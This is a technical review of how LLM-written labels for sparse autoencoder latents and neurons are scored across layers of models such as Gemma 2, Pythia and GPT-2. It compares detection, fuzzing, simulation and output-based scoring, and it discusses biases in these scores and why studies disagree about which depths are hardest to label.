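An output-role label describes which tokens a latent makes the model more likely to produce next, so the scorer can easily look for them in the wrong place. EleutherAI describes a latent in Pythia that fires on function words and punctuation but promotes words such as "her" and "she". Its correct label would be "promotes gendered pronouns". To use this label, the scorer has to predict where the model is likely to produce a pronoun. If it looks for pronouns in the text instead, it will reject a highlighted comma in fuzzing and mark the wrong token in simulation, as in the last row of the table.

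Output-role labels can score better on detection, but only if the promoted word appears in the passage. Often it doesn't, because a latent can make a word more likely without the text going on to use it. A human labeled one of Parkhamchuk and Payne's latents as anticipating a next token related to applications. That label scored 55% on detection, compared with 85.5% for a pipeline label based on the input text, although Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human label more accurate. Selecting labels by score would favor the input label here. All three scores are therefore poor tests of output-role labels, and a low score doesn't show that such a label is wrong.

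### How closely the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues compared the methods on labels for 800 latents from four layers of Gemma 2 9B. They also asked people to rate 81 labels against passages on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens). The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare how two measures rank the same labels.

| | Detection | Simulation | Human ratings |
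|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | – | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | 0.44 | – | 0.60 |

Fuzzing agrees fairly well with both of the other scores, but detection and simulation often rank labels differently. A weak simulation scorer explains only a little of this disagreement. On a smaller set of 100 latents, replacing Llama 3.1 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for simulation raised the simulation score's correlation with detection from 0.31 to 0.38 and with fuzzing from 0.69 to 0.75.

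Fuzzing's lead in the human ratings may come partly from the rating scale, because the top rating is about tokens, which fuzzing also tests. The same caution applies to a second study. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) showed people five passages with highlighted tokens and asked which one did not activate the latent, a task that required no label. Across 56 latents in SmolLM2 135M, a small model, people's accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.69 with the labels' fuzzing scores and 0.50 with their detection scores. Fuzzing seems the best single choice for labels meant to identify which tokens activate a latent. But if late latents respond to broader contexts, detection may be the better test of what their labels add.

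### Easy negatives

The inactive passages in these tests, called negatives, usually come from random text. For example, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses ten random inactive sentences per latent for detection. Most latents are active in less than 0.1% of text, so random passages rarely come close to activating them. This makes labels look more precise than they are, in ways that depend on the kind of label.

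Random negatives rarely show when a word label leaves out necessary context. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but it would still score well on detection because random passages seldom contain "stop". It can also score well on simulation if the test has few passages with "stop" in other contexts.

When detection misses an error in a topic label, the label is usually too broad. If a latent fires only on passages about vaccine trials, the label "medicine" will still separate them from random text, most of which has nothing to do with medicine. Syntax labels benefit less from random negatives, because random passages contain plenty of verbs and prepositions. Detection with random negatives therefore favours labels for rare words and topics over labels for syntax. Guo and colleagues found that syntactic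 latents in GPT-2 XL were most common about a sixth of the way through the layers, so detection scores could dip there even if the labels were equally good at every layer.

Harder negatives would reveal more of these errors. Passages with "stop" in other contexts would show the error in the first label, and passages about surgery the error in the second. EleutherAI proposed finding such passages automatically by searching for text that activates a latent with a similar decoder vector but not the latent being labeled.

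*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores for tests with negatives of this kind. Qwen2.5 32B wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen latents per dictionary, and Mistral Small 24B used those labels to predict which passages activate each latent. As in Heap and colleagues' tests, the scores are areas under an ROC curve, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Random negatives | Negatives that activate a similar latent |
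|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.832 | 0.708 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |

With harder negatives, the labels for Gemma 2 9B lose almost half their margin over chance, and their lead over the GPT-2 labels disappears. The lead also disappears when Qwen and Mistral swap roles. A difference between two layers could disappear in the same way, because much of the gap between two sets of labels can depend on how easy the negatives are. These results don't separate labels for words from labels for topics, so they can't show which kind loses more.

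### Baselines

Paulo and colleagues' baselines (0.51 for random labels and about 0.55 for a dictionary with random weights) are medians, and scores for individual latents vary widely around them. A quarter of random labels scored at least 0.57 on fuzzing and a quarter scored 0.45 or less, so a score of 0.57 is weak evidence that a label is right. Averages over many latents are more reliable, but small differences between layers still need error bars.

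These baselines also don't reveal clues in the test itself. Chen examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random latents at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. In 91% of the activating passages, the strongest activation is on the middle token. The wrong highlights in inactive passages almost never fall there. Answering yes whenever the middle token is highlighted, without using the label, scores 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Neuronpedia doesn't store the highlights, so Chen reconstructed them from the software.

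The language models may not use this clue. Three scorers each had only 11 activating passages in which the middle token wasn't highlighted, and each accepted 9 or 10 of them. In a separate simulation test on 49 latents, the average score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages to 0.331 on ordinary text, but the latents ranked similarly on both (Spearman correlation 0.73). Differences in passage length and in the share of inactive passages may explain some of the drop. Rankings within one test setup may therefore be more trustworthy than the scores.

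The number of highlights is a clue to the right answer, which could affect comparisons between layers. In the stored tests, activating passages have highlights only on tokens with at least 30% of the strongest activation, while inactive passages get as many highlights as the latent's average number of active tokens. For a latent that always fires on exactly one token, both counts are one. For a latent that fires weakly on many tokens, the inactive passages have more highlights, so the count reveals which passages are inactive. In the first 50 latents of the same dictionary, the language models were somewhat more accurate on latents where counting highlights works better, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.3. Chen leaves open whether the models use the count. If they do, fuzzing scores are too high for diffuse latents, and a real drop in label quality between word-level and diffuse layers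 would look smaller than it is.

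## At which depth labels score worst

Studies disagree about the depth at which labels score worst. In early work on neurons and on a small Pythia model, labels did worse, or lost their lead over other methods, in later layers. In a later test of Gemma Scope, scores were lowest in the first few layers and then stayed level. The studies differ in which units they labelled, how they scored the labels and how sparse their dictionaries were, so depth may not explain the disagreement.

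### Lower scores in late layers

The idea that late layers are harder to label comes from work on neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) introduced simulation scoring and used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. Most labels scored poorly, and only about one in 300 (more than 1,000) scored at least 0.8. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes on this work, describes scores that fall with depth. At layer 10, about a fifth of the way up, the average was already down to 0.147 on a test that mixed strongly activating passages with random ones.

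Scores also dropped sharply when the labelled model was larger. OpenAI suggested that this may be because later layers are harder to explain. That explanation requires the number of layers below a neuron to matter, not just its relative depth. If only relative depth mattered, a 12-layer model and a 48-layer model would have the same proportion of hard layers and about the same average score, so something else about larger models would have to be lowering their scores.

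Atkinson and Feucht also describe a decline in scores in later layers of BERT, where the units came from an early form of dictionary learning and weren't neurons. Their labelling method, SASC, has a language model summarise short phrases that activate a unit and then write new text to fit the summary. The score is how far the new text raises the unit's activation, in standard deviations, so nobody has to predict activations token by token. But relying on short phrases puts units that depend on a longer context at a disadvantage. If such units are more common in later layers, the method alone could produce some of the decline.

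The main evidence on sparse autoencoders comes from Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues' *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They trained dictionaries on the residual stream of Pythia 70M, which has six layers, and labelled 150 latents per layer. GPT-4 wrote each label from five strongly activating passages, and GPT-3.5 then used the label to predict the latent's activations on five other strongly activating passages and five random ones. For comparison, they also labelled directions from simpler methods, such as independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose activations are statistically independent.

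The latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. At layer 4, the second to last, they were about level with ICA, and in the last layer they were barely better than the alternatives. The lead could have shrunk because the alternatives improved, so it doesn't show that the latents' own scores fell. Each score is based on only 640 tokens of text.

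Cunningham and colleagues give several possible reasons for the shrinking lead. Autoencoders may work less well in late layers, or late latents may be more complex because they build on earlier ones. Many late latents may also be easier to describe by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 had no information about. They add that language models sometimes miss patterns centred on the previous or next token instead of the current one. The first reason is about the quality of the dictionary, while the others are about how hard the latents are to describe.

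### Lower scores in early layers

Paulo and colleagues found a different pattern in the 131,000-latent dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. They scored about 300 labels per layer on detection and fuzzing. Scores were lowest in the earliest layers and roughly constant after the first few. This is the most direct comparison of layers because the explainer, scorer and dictionary width were the same throughout. However, Heap and colleagues got similar scores across the layers of large models with randomised weights, so constant scores don't show that the model's concepts are equally clear at every later depth.

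A newer set of scores covers more models but fewer depths. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested labels at about 25, 50, 65 and 85% depth in five Gemma 3 models, GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. GPT-4o-mini labelled up to 100 latents per group at each depth. As in detection, the score was accuracy at picking out whole passages that activate the latent. Bolik and colleagues compared groups of latents, not layers, and report no trend with depth. Their shallowest dictionaries are about a quarter of the way up, so the results can't show whether scores dip in the first few layers.

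Human ratings could help settle the matter, but the best-known set for Gemma has a similar gap. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Varma and colleagues, 2024) used human raters and simulation scores to evaluate dictionaries at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, roughly a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up. It compared JumpReLU with TopK and a third type of autoencoder, and found little difference between them on either measure. Its main results group the latents by type of autoencoder, not by layer.

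| Units | Model | Kind of score | Result by depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | GPT-2 XL | Simulation | Falls with depth |
| Units from early dictionary learning | BERT | Activation on text written to fit the label | Falls in later layers |
| Residual-stream latents | Pythia 70M | Simulation | Lead over other methods almost disappears by the last layer |
| Residual-stream latents | Gemma 2 9B | Detection and fuzzing | Lowest in the first layers, then level |
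| Residual-stream latents | Eight models | Detection | No reported trend between 25% and 85% |

### Neurons are harder to label at any depth

The GPT-2 XL result may have more to do with neurons than with layers. Paulo and colleagues labelled neurons with the same pipeline they used for latents, counting only the 32 most active neurons on each token to make them sparser. In Gemma 2 9B, the median fuzzing score was 0.62 for neurons and 0.76 for latents. In Llama 3.1 8B, latents scored 0.81 and neurons scored 0.55, no better than a dictionary with random weights.

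A layer with poorly labelled neurons can contain other directions that are easy to label. Bills and colleagues searched for such directions in layer 10. They started from a random direction, had a label written for it, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched the ones the label predicted, and repeated these steps. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Because the search optimised the score itself, 0.718 is not what a typical concept at layer 10 would get.

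An average simulation score of 0.147 can fall with depth by only about 0.15 before it reaches zero, the chance score, at which the labels are useless. Changing the units at layer 10 made a much larger difference, raising the average by 0.57.

Neuron labels that scored well may still be unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons were active on all text about the concept in their GPT-4 label and on no other text. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates. If the simulation test inflated scores most for labels for single words, it could have exaggerated the gap between early and late neurons.

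The difference between neurons and latents could therefore explain why Bills and colleagues found a decline and Paulo and colleagues didn't, but not the results for Pythia and BERT, where the units came from dictionaries.

### Simulation can fall while detection stays level

The type of score may better explain the Pythia result. Topic labels tend to do worse on simulation than on detection. If latents in late layers respond more often to topics or other broad contexts, simulation scores would fall with depth but detection scores would not.

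EleutherAI describes another bias that could raise scores in early layers. Simulation favours recall, which means finding the text that activates a latent, over precision, which means rejecting text that doesn't. It therefore tends to score labels too highly when they name the right word but leave out necessary context. Such labels should be most common where latents are tied to words.

The fuzzing scores count against this explanation. Fuzzing also tests individual tokens and ranks labels much as simulation does. If late labels were bad at identifying tokens, fuzzing scores should have fallen with depth in Gemma as well, but they stayed level. The explanation could still hold if the wrong highlights were in unrelated passages, because fuzzing then behaves more like detection.

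A clean test would apply both kinds of score to the same labels and report the results for each layer. Paulo and colleagues applied both to 800 labels from four layers of Gemma 2 9B, but they compared the scores only across the whole set, so their results don't show whether simulation scores fall with depth where detection scores don't.

Model size may matter too. One layer of Pythia 70M covers as much relative depth as seven layers of Gemma 2 9B. If the early dip in Gemma depends on relative depth, it could end within Pythia's first layer, but if it depends on the number of blocks, the same dip should appear at the start of both models.

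### Sparsity also changes the scores

The number of active latents per token can vary widely between layers, even within one suite of dictionaries. In the Gemma dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues labelled, the average is 30 at layer 0, 66 at layer 6 and 30 at layer 13. Even neighbouring layers can differ sharply, with 54 at layer 25 and 32 at layer 26. If this number affects label scores, it could create or hide a trend with depth.

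Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) provide a way to estimate the effect in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They trained dictionaries at layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small. Some were trained in the ordinary way, to reconstruct the residual stream, and others to preserve the model's predictions and its activations in later layers. GPT-4 Turbo labelled about 200 latents from each dictionary, and GPT-3.5 Turbo simulated their activations on passages that strongly activated them.

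The two types of dictionary were compared twice, first matched on how much they harmed the model's predictions and then on the number of active latents. The last column gives the prediction-preserving dictionary's average simulation score minus the ordinary dictionary's.

| Layer | Matched on | Active latents, ordinary | Active latents, prediction-preserving | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
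| 2 | Harm to predictions | 73.5 | 36.2 | 0.08 |
| 2 | Active latents | 18.4 | 17.9 | −0.01 |
| 6 | Harm to predictions | 69.4 | 36.8 | 0.10 |
| 6 | Active latents | 42.8 | 36.8 | −0.01 |
| 10 | Harm to predictions | 162.7 | 70.2 | 0.02 |
| 10 | Active latents | 74.9 | 70.2 | 0.03 |

Only the differences of 0.08 and 0.10 are statistically significant, and both disappear when the numbers of active latents are similar. Both comparisons at layer 6 use the same prediction-preserving dictionary, so we can also compare the two ordinary dictionaries indirectly. The one with 42.8 active latents scored about 0.11 higher than the one with 69.4. At layer 10, the same calculation gives almost no difference between ordinary dictionaries with 74.9 and 162.7 active latents. Sparser dictionaries can therefore get noticeably better labels, but not at every layer.

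This doesn't explain the early dip in Gemma. Layer 0 has one of the sparsest dictionaries in the set, so its labels should score relatively well if sparsity helps. Layer 13 is just as sparse and falls in the range of layers where scores are level. Across that range, the number of active latents varies between 30 and 56 without an obvious effect on the scores. Sparsity could still have affected the Pythia result, because Cunningham and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty at every layer, and the same penalty can produce different numbers of active latents.

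Using the same number of active latents at every layer wouldn't make the comparison entirely fair either. Braun and colleagues' ordinary dictionaries all had 69 to 75 active latents per token, but the later ones lost more of the information that the model needs. Replacing the residual stream with the dictionary's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.016 at layer 2, 0.144 at layer 6 and 0.202 at layer 10. Keeping the increase in loss equal across layers would take more active latents in later layers, which could lower the label scores.

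A layer's average score also leaves out latents that rarely fire. Cunningham and colleagues skipped latents active in fewer than 20 of 50,000 passages, and Bolik and colleagues dropped latents that fired only in their few strongest examples. If latents that rarely fire are harder to label and more common at some depths, these averages overstate label quality at those depths.

### What weak labels look like

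Paulo and colleagues published a small sample of labels for latents that were active on one randomly chosen piece of web text. They chose four tokens and then picked active latents at random from several layers of Gemma 2 9B. The labels below are shortened.

| Layer (of 0 to 41) | Label | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 0 | Nouns for sports, social groups and objects | 0.70 | 0.57 |
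| 0 | Adjectives for a person's expertise | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 5 | Feminine pronouns and nouns | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 5 | A pronoun that starts a quotation | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 15 | Pronouns as subjects or objects | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 20 | Actions, services or objects on online platforms | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 40 | Verbs of necessity, ability or opportunity | 0.63 | 0.59 |

Eight labels are too few to establish a trend, but they show how labels fail. The two weak labels at layer 0 are lists of very general kinds of noun. Their fuzzing scores are close to the median of 0.55 for a dictionary with random weights, so they barely help the scorer find the active tokens. The weak label at layer 40 is a similar list, with verbs instead of nouns. In all three cases, the explainer seems to have named the part of speech because it couldn't find anything more specific. We can't tell from a low score alone whether there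 was something more specific to find.

The weak labels at layer 0 are surprising if early latents mostly stand for words, because a latent for one word should be easy to label. The third label at layer 0 did score well. At least one AI agent has also done best at layer 0 when labelling the input side of latents, so the first layer isn't hard for every method.

Paulo and colleagues don't explain the dip. One possibility is that many layer 0 latents stand for groups of tokens that have little in common. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, nearly twice the number of latents in the dictionary, so many tokens can't have their own latent. With about 30 active latents per token, the dictionary could represent each token by a combination of latents. Each of these latents would be shared with other tokens, and the tokens that share one might look to an explainer like an odd collection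 of nouns.

Two findings give this idea some indirect support. Cho and colleagues found that almost 99% of the latents in GPT-2 Small's first dictionary fail a strict test for single words, although the test probably rejects some genuine single-word latents. Paulo and colleagues' labels for Gemma dictionaries with 16,000 latents had lower median scores than those for the wide dictionaries, at 0.70 against 0.74 on detection and 0.73 against 0.76 on fuzzing. More latents would mean less sharing, so the wide dictionaries should score higher, as the idea predicts. But these scores aren't specific to layer 0, where the difference should be largest.

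### Latents that depend on context

Later latents may also be hard to label because they depend more on the surrounding text. Bolik and colleagues measured how many of the latents active on a noun switch off when an adjective comes before it, as when "shovel" becomes "yellow shovel". Typically between 20 and 60% switched off, depending on the layer and the number of adjectives, even though the noun means the same thing in both cases. The share often rose with depth, and with one adjective it levelled off at around 50% in deeper layers.

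The latents that switched off tended to have slightly lower label scores than the ones that stayed on. Bolik and colleagues call this weak evidence that current labels capture the switched-off latents less well, since the error bars of the two groups overlap. But the bars show the standard deviation across latents, not the uncertainty of the average. With 100 latents, the standard error of the average is a tenth of the standard deviation, so the averages could differ reliably even though the bars overlap.

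In Gemma 2 9B, detection and fuzzing scores didn't fall with depth, although they should fall somewhat if context-dependent latents are harder to label and more common in later layers. The expected drop may be too small to show up in medians of 300 labels, or other changes between layers may cancel it out.

When Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer more context by doubling passage length from 32 to 64 tokens, the median detection score fell from 0.74 to 0.70 and the median fuzzing score from 0.76 to 0.74. Longer passages may help with some latents that depend on distant words, but they also contain more irrelevant text. These medians aren't broken down by layer, so a loss for early latents could hide a benefit for late ones.

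### The "buff" and food latents

The choice of passages can affect a label's score more than the layer does. The effect is large for two latents from Gemma 2 9B, one for words that contain "buff" and one for food.

| Latent | Passages given to the explainer | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buff", layer 8 | Whole activation range | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| "Buff", layer 8 | Strongest only | 0.74 | 0.80 |
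| Food, layer 32 | Whole activation range | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Food, layer 32 | Strongest only | 0.89 | 0.89 |

When labels are scored on passages from the whole activation range, the early latent's label appears excellent and the late latent's almost useless, but the late latent's label is better when only the passages with the strongest activations are used.

Two cases don't prove a trend, and Paulo and colleagues chose these two to illustrate opposite ways that sampling can go wrong. Still, labelling spelling latents might require a broad sample, because their strongest passages can share a meaning by accident, as the ones about buffers do. Labelling topic latents might require strong examples, because their weaker activations fall on all sorts of words. If topic latents were more common in late layers, broad sampling would make late labels look worse than they need to.

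In their tests on a larger set of latents, the choice of passages made much less difference on average. Sampling evenly across the activation range gave median scores of 0.74 on detection and 0.77 on fuzzing, compared with 0.72 and 0.73 for the strongest passages alone. The medians could still be this similar if scores rose sharply for some latents and fell sharply for others. Separate results for early and late layers would show whether the best sampling method changes with depth.

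Sampling is also a poor explanation for the conflict between the studies. Bills et al. and Cunningham et al. gave the explainer only strongly activating passages, while Paulo et al. sampled more broadly. If late latents usually behaved like the food latent, the first two studies should have had better late-layer labels than the third, but theirs were the ones that scored badly.

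## Whether late labels fail because explainers see only the input

An explainer usually gets only the passages where a latent is active. If the latent is best described by its effect on what the model outputs next, the explainer has no direct evidence of that effect. This could explain why late-layer labels are bad. If it does, labels written from a latent's effects on the output should succeed where ordinary labels fail, mostly in late layers.

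For example, the "reputation" latent at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B (number 157) has a simple effect on the output, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. Paulo and colleagues give it a detection score of 0.6, compared with a median of 0.74 for the dictionary and about 0.5 for random labels.

The latent does respond to the text. It is active where a word about reputation is likely to come next, such as after "the scandal damaged the company's" or "over the years she earned a". These phrases share almost no words and no topic, so an explainer that sees only the input has to work out what the model would predict after each one, which means repeating much of the model's own computation. An explainer that sees the words the latent promotes only has to recognize that they are about reputation. Paulo and colleagues point out that this difference could matter more for very capable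 models, because the conditions that activate a latent may be hard to work out even when its effect is simple.

A score of 0.6 isn't rare, since a quarter of the labels for this dictionary score 0.63 or less on detection. We can't tell from one example how many of those latents clearly affect the output.

### Intervention scoring

To find out, Paulo and colleagues scored labels by how well they described latents' effects on the model's output. For each latent, they took 40 passages that activate it and cut each one off at the first active token. The explainer got ten of these passages, along with the tokens that became more likely when the latent was turned up, and wrote a label for the effect. Gemma continued each of the other 30 passages for up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the latent turned up. The scorer then estimated how probable the label was as a description of each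 continuation.

If $z$ is the label, $I$ the intervention (turning the latent up) and $\pi$ the set of passages, the intervention score is

$$S(I,z;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{i\sim G_I(x)}\big[\log p(z\mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g\sim G(x)}\big[\log p(z\mid g)\big]\Big] .$$

Here $G(x)$ is the normal continuations of passage $x$, $G_I(x)$ is the continuations with the latent turned up, and $p$ is the scorer's probability. Suppose the scorer gives the label "reputation" a probability of 1% after the normal text and 4% after the altered text. The score for that passage is $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$. A label that fits both texts equally well scores zero.

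Turning a latent up further would inflate this score. A strong enough push makes the model produce much the same thing after every passage, and such output is trivially easy to describe. Interventions are therefore comparable only at equal strength, which Paulo and colleagues define as the average KL divergence between the normal next-token probabilities and the altered ones:

$$\sigma(I;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{model}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{model},I}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big] .$$

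$\sigma$ is zero if the intervention changes nothing, and it grows as the probabilities move away from their normal values. For each latent, they searched for the intervention strength that brought $\sigma$ to within about 10% of a fixed target. At a fixed $\sigma$, a higher score means the change is easier to describe, not that it is larger.

The average score rises with depth, as the claim predicts. But at layer 32, the correlation between intervention scores and the fuzzing scores of ordinary labels is only slightly negative. If missing output evidence were the main reason for bad labels, the latents with the worst ordinary labels should mostly be those with the clearest effects. The slight correlation suggests that some badly labelled latents resemble the "reputation" latent, while others are hard to describe from either their inputs or their outputs.

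Noise could also weaken the correlation. Llama 3.1 8B both wrote and scored the output labels. It is much smaller than the model that wrote the ordinary labels, and eight tokens of text give a scorer little information. But noise doesn't explain why there is little correlation at layer 41, the last layer, where intervention scores are high and the claim should hold best. Paulo and colleagues say the reason is unclear.

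### Labels written from effects

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary labels with two kinds of label based on the latent's effect on the output. For vocabulary projection, the explainer gets the tokens at the top and bottom of the latent's output list. For token change, they turned the latent up on 32 random pieces of text and gave the explainer the tokens whose logits changed most on average. Projection needs only one matrix multiplication, but unlike token change, it ignores what later layers do with the latent's contribution.

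They gave every label an input test and an output test. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the latent according to the label and five unrelated ones. The label passed if the latent was more active, on average, on the first five. If a label is wrong, the latent will usually be inactive on all ten sentences, which counts as a failure, so useless labels should pass far less than 50% of the time.

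In the output test, the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think" with the latent turned up or down, at fixed KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. GPT-4o mini then read the label and three sets of continuations, two of which came from other latents, and had to pick the set that matched. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

In the residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, ordinary labels passed the output test 49.2% of the time, projection labels 56.5% and token-change labels 54.9%. The advantage of projection and token-change labels over ordinary ones was smaller or absent in other dictionaries. The table gives pass rates for two of them, averaged over all layers.

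| Evidence for the label | GPT-2 Small, residual stream: input | Output | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP output: input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 44.4% | 44.1% | 56.4% | 49.6% |
| Vocabulary projection | 23.7% | 42.8% | 20.2% | 48.2% |
| Token change | 25.4% | 43.4% | 25.4% | 53.1% |
| Activating text and token change | 58.8% | 47.2% | 65.8% | 48.9% |
| All three | 60.4% | 47.2% | 62.7% | 51.6% |

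The margin of error is two to three points, so the three single methods do about equally well on the output test in GPT-2 Small. Labels written only from effects do far worse than ordinary ones on the input test in both dictionaries, so they can add to ordinary labels but can't replace them.

Unexpectedly, combining evidence helps mostly on the input test. Adding the promoted tokens to the activating text raised the pass rate in GPT-2 Small from 44% to about 60%. This makes some sense in a model that uses one matrix to embed and unembed tokens, because the tokens a latent promotes tend to be the ones it detects. But Llama 3.1 has separate matrices, and its pass rate rose by more than nine points with token change. Some of the gain may come from longer labels. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that these give the sentence writer more chances to include a token that activates the latent, and one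 such token per sentence is enough. For Gemma, the combined labels beat the best single method by 6 to 10% on both tests.

Layer depth affects projection more than the other methods. Projection's labels do badly on the output test in early layers and improve gradually in later ones, where fewer layers remain to change the latent's contribution.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared ordinary and projection labels by hand for 100 Gemma latents whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels had much the same meaning for 41% of the latents and no clear relation for 13%. For 23%, the output label was more general, and for another 23%, the two labels described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one latent is active in text about business competition and promotes the idea of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". An explainer that sees only the activating text could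 write an accurate label that leaves out war.

Output evidence also helped with latents that seem never to activate. Neuronpedia lists some latents in Gemma 2 2B as dead because nothing in its text sample activates them, so an ordinary explainer has no examples to work from. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the two output-side methods to build new prompts, which activated 62% of the dead latents they tested in the residual stream. In 73% of all their successes, including those in MLP dictionaries, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. Most of these latents therefore responded to something simple that the text sample lacked.

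### Detecting a word and producing it

The input and output scores from Arad and colleagues need no labels. The input score compares a latent's activating tokens with its output list. The output score takes the token from that list that ranks highest in the model's next-token prediction, and combines its rank $r$ with its probability $p$:

$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{turned up}} - P_{\text{normal}} ,$$

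where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If turning the latent up makes "hair" the most likely next word, with a probability of 0.8, the score is close to 0.8.

High input scores occur mostly in early layers and high output scores in late ones, and few latents have both. This fits the claim that late latents are mainly about output, but a low input score doesn't mean the activating text is hard to describe. A latent that fires on "salon" and "barber" and promotes "hair" would have an input score of zero, but any explainer could label it.

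The exceptions, which have high input and output scores, show another way an ordinary label can be incomplete. Two of them detect a word and promote another that often follows it. One, at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, has an input score of 0.87 and an output list headed by forms of "contact". Turning it up makes the model write "lenses", which is further down the list. The other, at layer 20, has "missions" at the top of its list and makes the model write "statement".

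Late layers also contain many latents with weak effects. Arad and colleagues counted how often words from the output list appeared in text generated with the latent turned up. In the later layers of both models (from layer 16 of 26 and layer 24 of 42), the average was about 0.8 per text. It rose to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only the latents with the highest output scores. An explainer given output evidence would learn little from it about the other latents.

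### A latent for tourism

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, used an AI agent called DAFI to write an input label for each latent, an output label, and an account of how the two are connected. DAFI then tests all three and revises any that fail, for up to ten rounds. The team ran it on 250 latents from Gemma 2 2B, 50 each at layers 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24.

DAFI's output score starts from $\Delta_v$, the change in the logit of token $v$ when the latent is turned up. A language model judges whether each token fits the output label, so that $a_v$ is 1 if it fits and 0 if not. With $T^+$ as the 30 tokens that rise most and $T^-$ as the 30 that fall most,

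$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{v\in T^+} a_v\,\Delta_v - \sum_{v\in T^-} a_v\,|\Delta_v|}{\sum_{v\in T^+}\Delta_v} .$$

For example, latent 14100 at layer 12 is active in text about tourism, and turning it up promotes destinations such as Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it raises "Malibu" by 4, "Kauai" by 3, "Puglia" by 2 and an unrelated token by 1, and lowers "Detroit" by 1. The label "holiday destinations" fits 9 of the 10 points of increase, so it scores 0.9. The label "place names" also fits "Detroit", so it loses 0.1 and scores 0.8. A strict judge would find that the label "words about the travel industry" fits none of the promoted tokens, so it would score 0.

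That last label might still be a good description of the text that activates the latent. "Holiday destinations" would be worse because it would miss a passage about tourist taxes that names no resort. The best description links the two. According to DAFI, tourism in the text leads the model towards specific places to visit.

An explainer that sees only the activating text could probably label this latent easily. The label would be simple and accurate but would leave out half of what the latent does. The "reputation" latent has a different problem, because even what activates it is hard to describe.

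The tourism latent seems to be the more typical case. After revision, 215 of the 250 latents had input and output labels that both passed DAFI's tests. The two labels had different meanings in 70.7% of these 215 latents. This includes 63.7% where the meanings had an understandable link, like the one between tourism and Malibu, and 7.0% where they had no established link.

The share depends on what counts as different. The 70.7% includes latents that go from trucks to "freight" and "loading", or from the king Mswati III to "Prince" and "Royal", although someone else might say that each stays on one topic. Two researchers who independently classified 40 latents agreed on the type of relation for 70% of them.

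Liu and colleagues don't report this share by layer, so it can't show that input and output differ more in late layers. Input and output also differ in early layers. The Mswati latent is at layer 0, as is one that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". An explainer that sees only the input would miss something about these latents too.

### How much of the gap DAFI closes

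DAFI tests an input label by measuring coverage and boundary rejection. Coverage is the share of prompts fitting the label that activate the latent. Boundary rejection is the share of closely related prompts, just outside the label, that leave the latent inactive. The table gives average scores for the agent's initial and final labels.

| Layer (of 0 to 25) | Coverage, before → after | Boundary rejection, before → after | Output score, before → after |
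|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.920 → 0.960 | 0.936 → 0.960 | 0.230 → 0.682 |
| 6 | 0.844 → 0.952 | 0.788 → 0.920 | 0.313 → 0.714 |
| 12 | 0.840 → 0.948 | 0.804 → 0.900 | 0.276 → 0.664 |
| 18 | 0.864 → 0.904 | 0.748 → 0.908 | 0.338 → 0.719 |
| 24 | 0.864 → 0.940 | 0.736 → 0.940 | 0.468 → 0.697 |

The initial input labels are clearly worse in later layers, mainly on boundary rejection. At layer 24, about a quarter of the near-miss prompts activated the latent, compared with 6% at layer 0. Revising the labels narrows the gap between these two layers from 0.20 to 0.02 on boundary rejection and from 0.056 to 0.020 on coverage. Layer 0 still scores best on both measures after revision.

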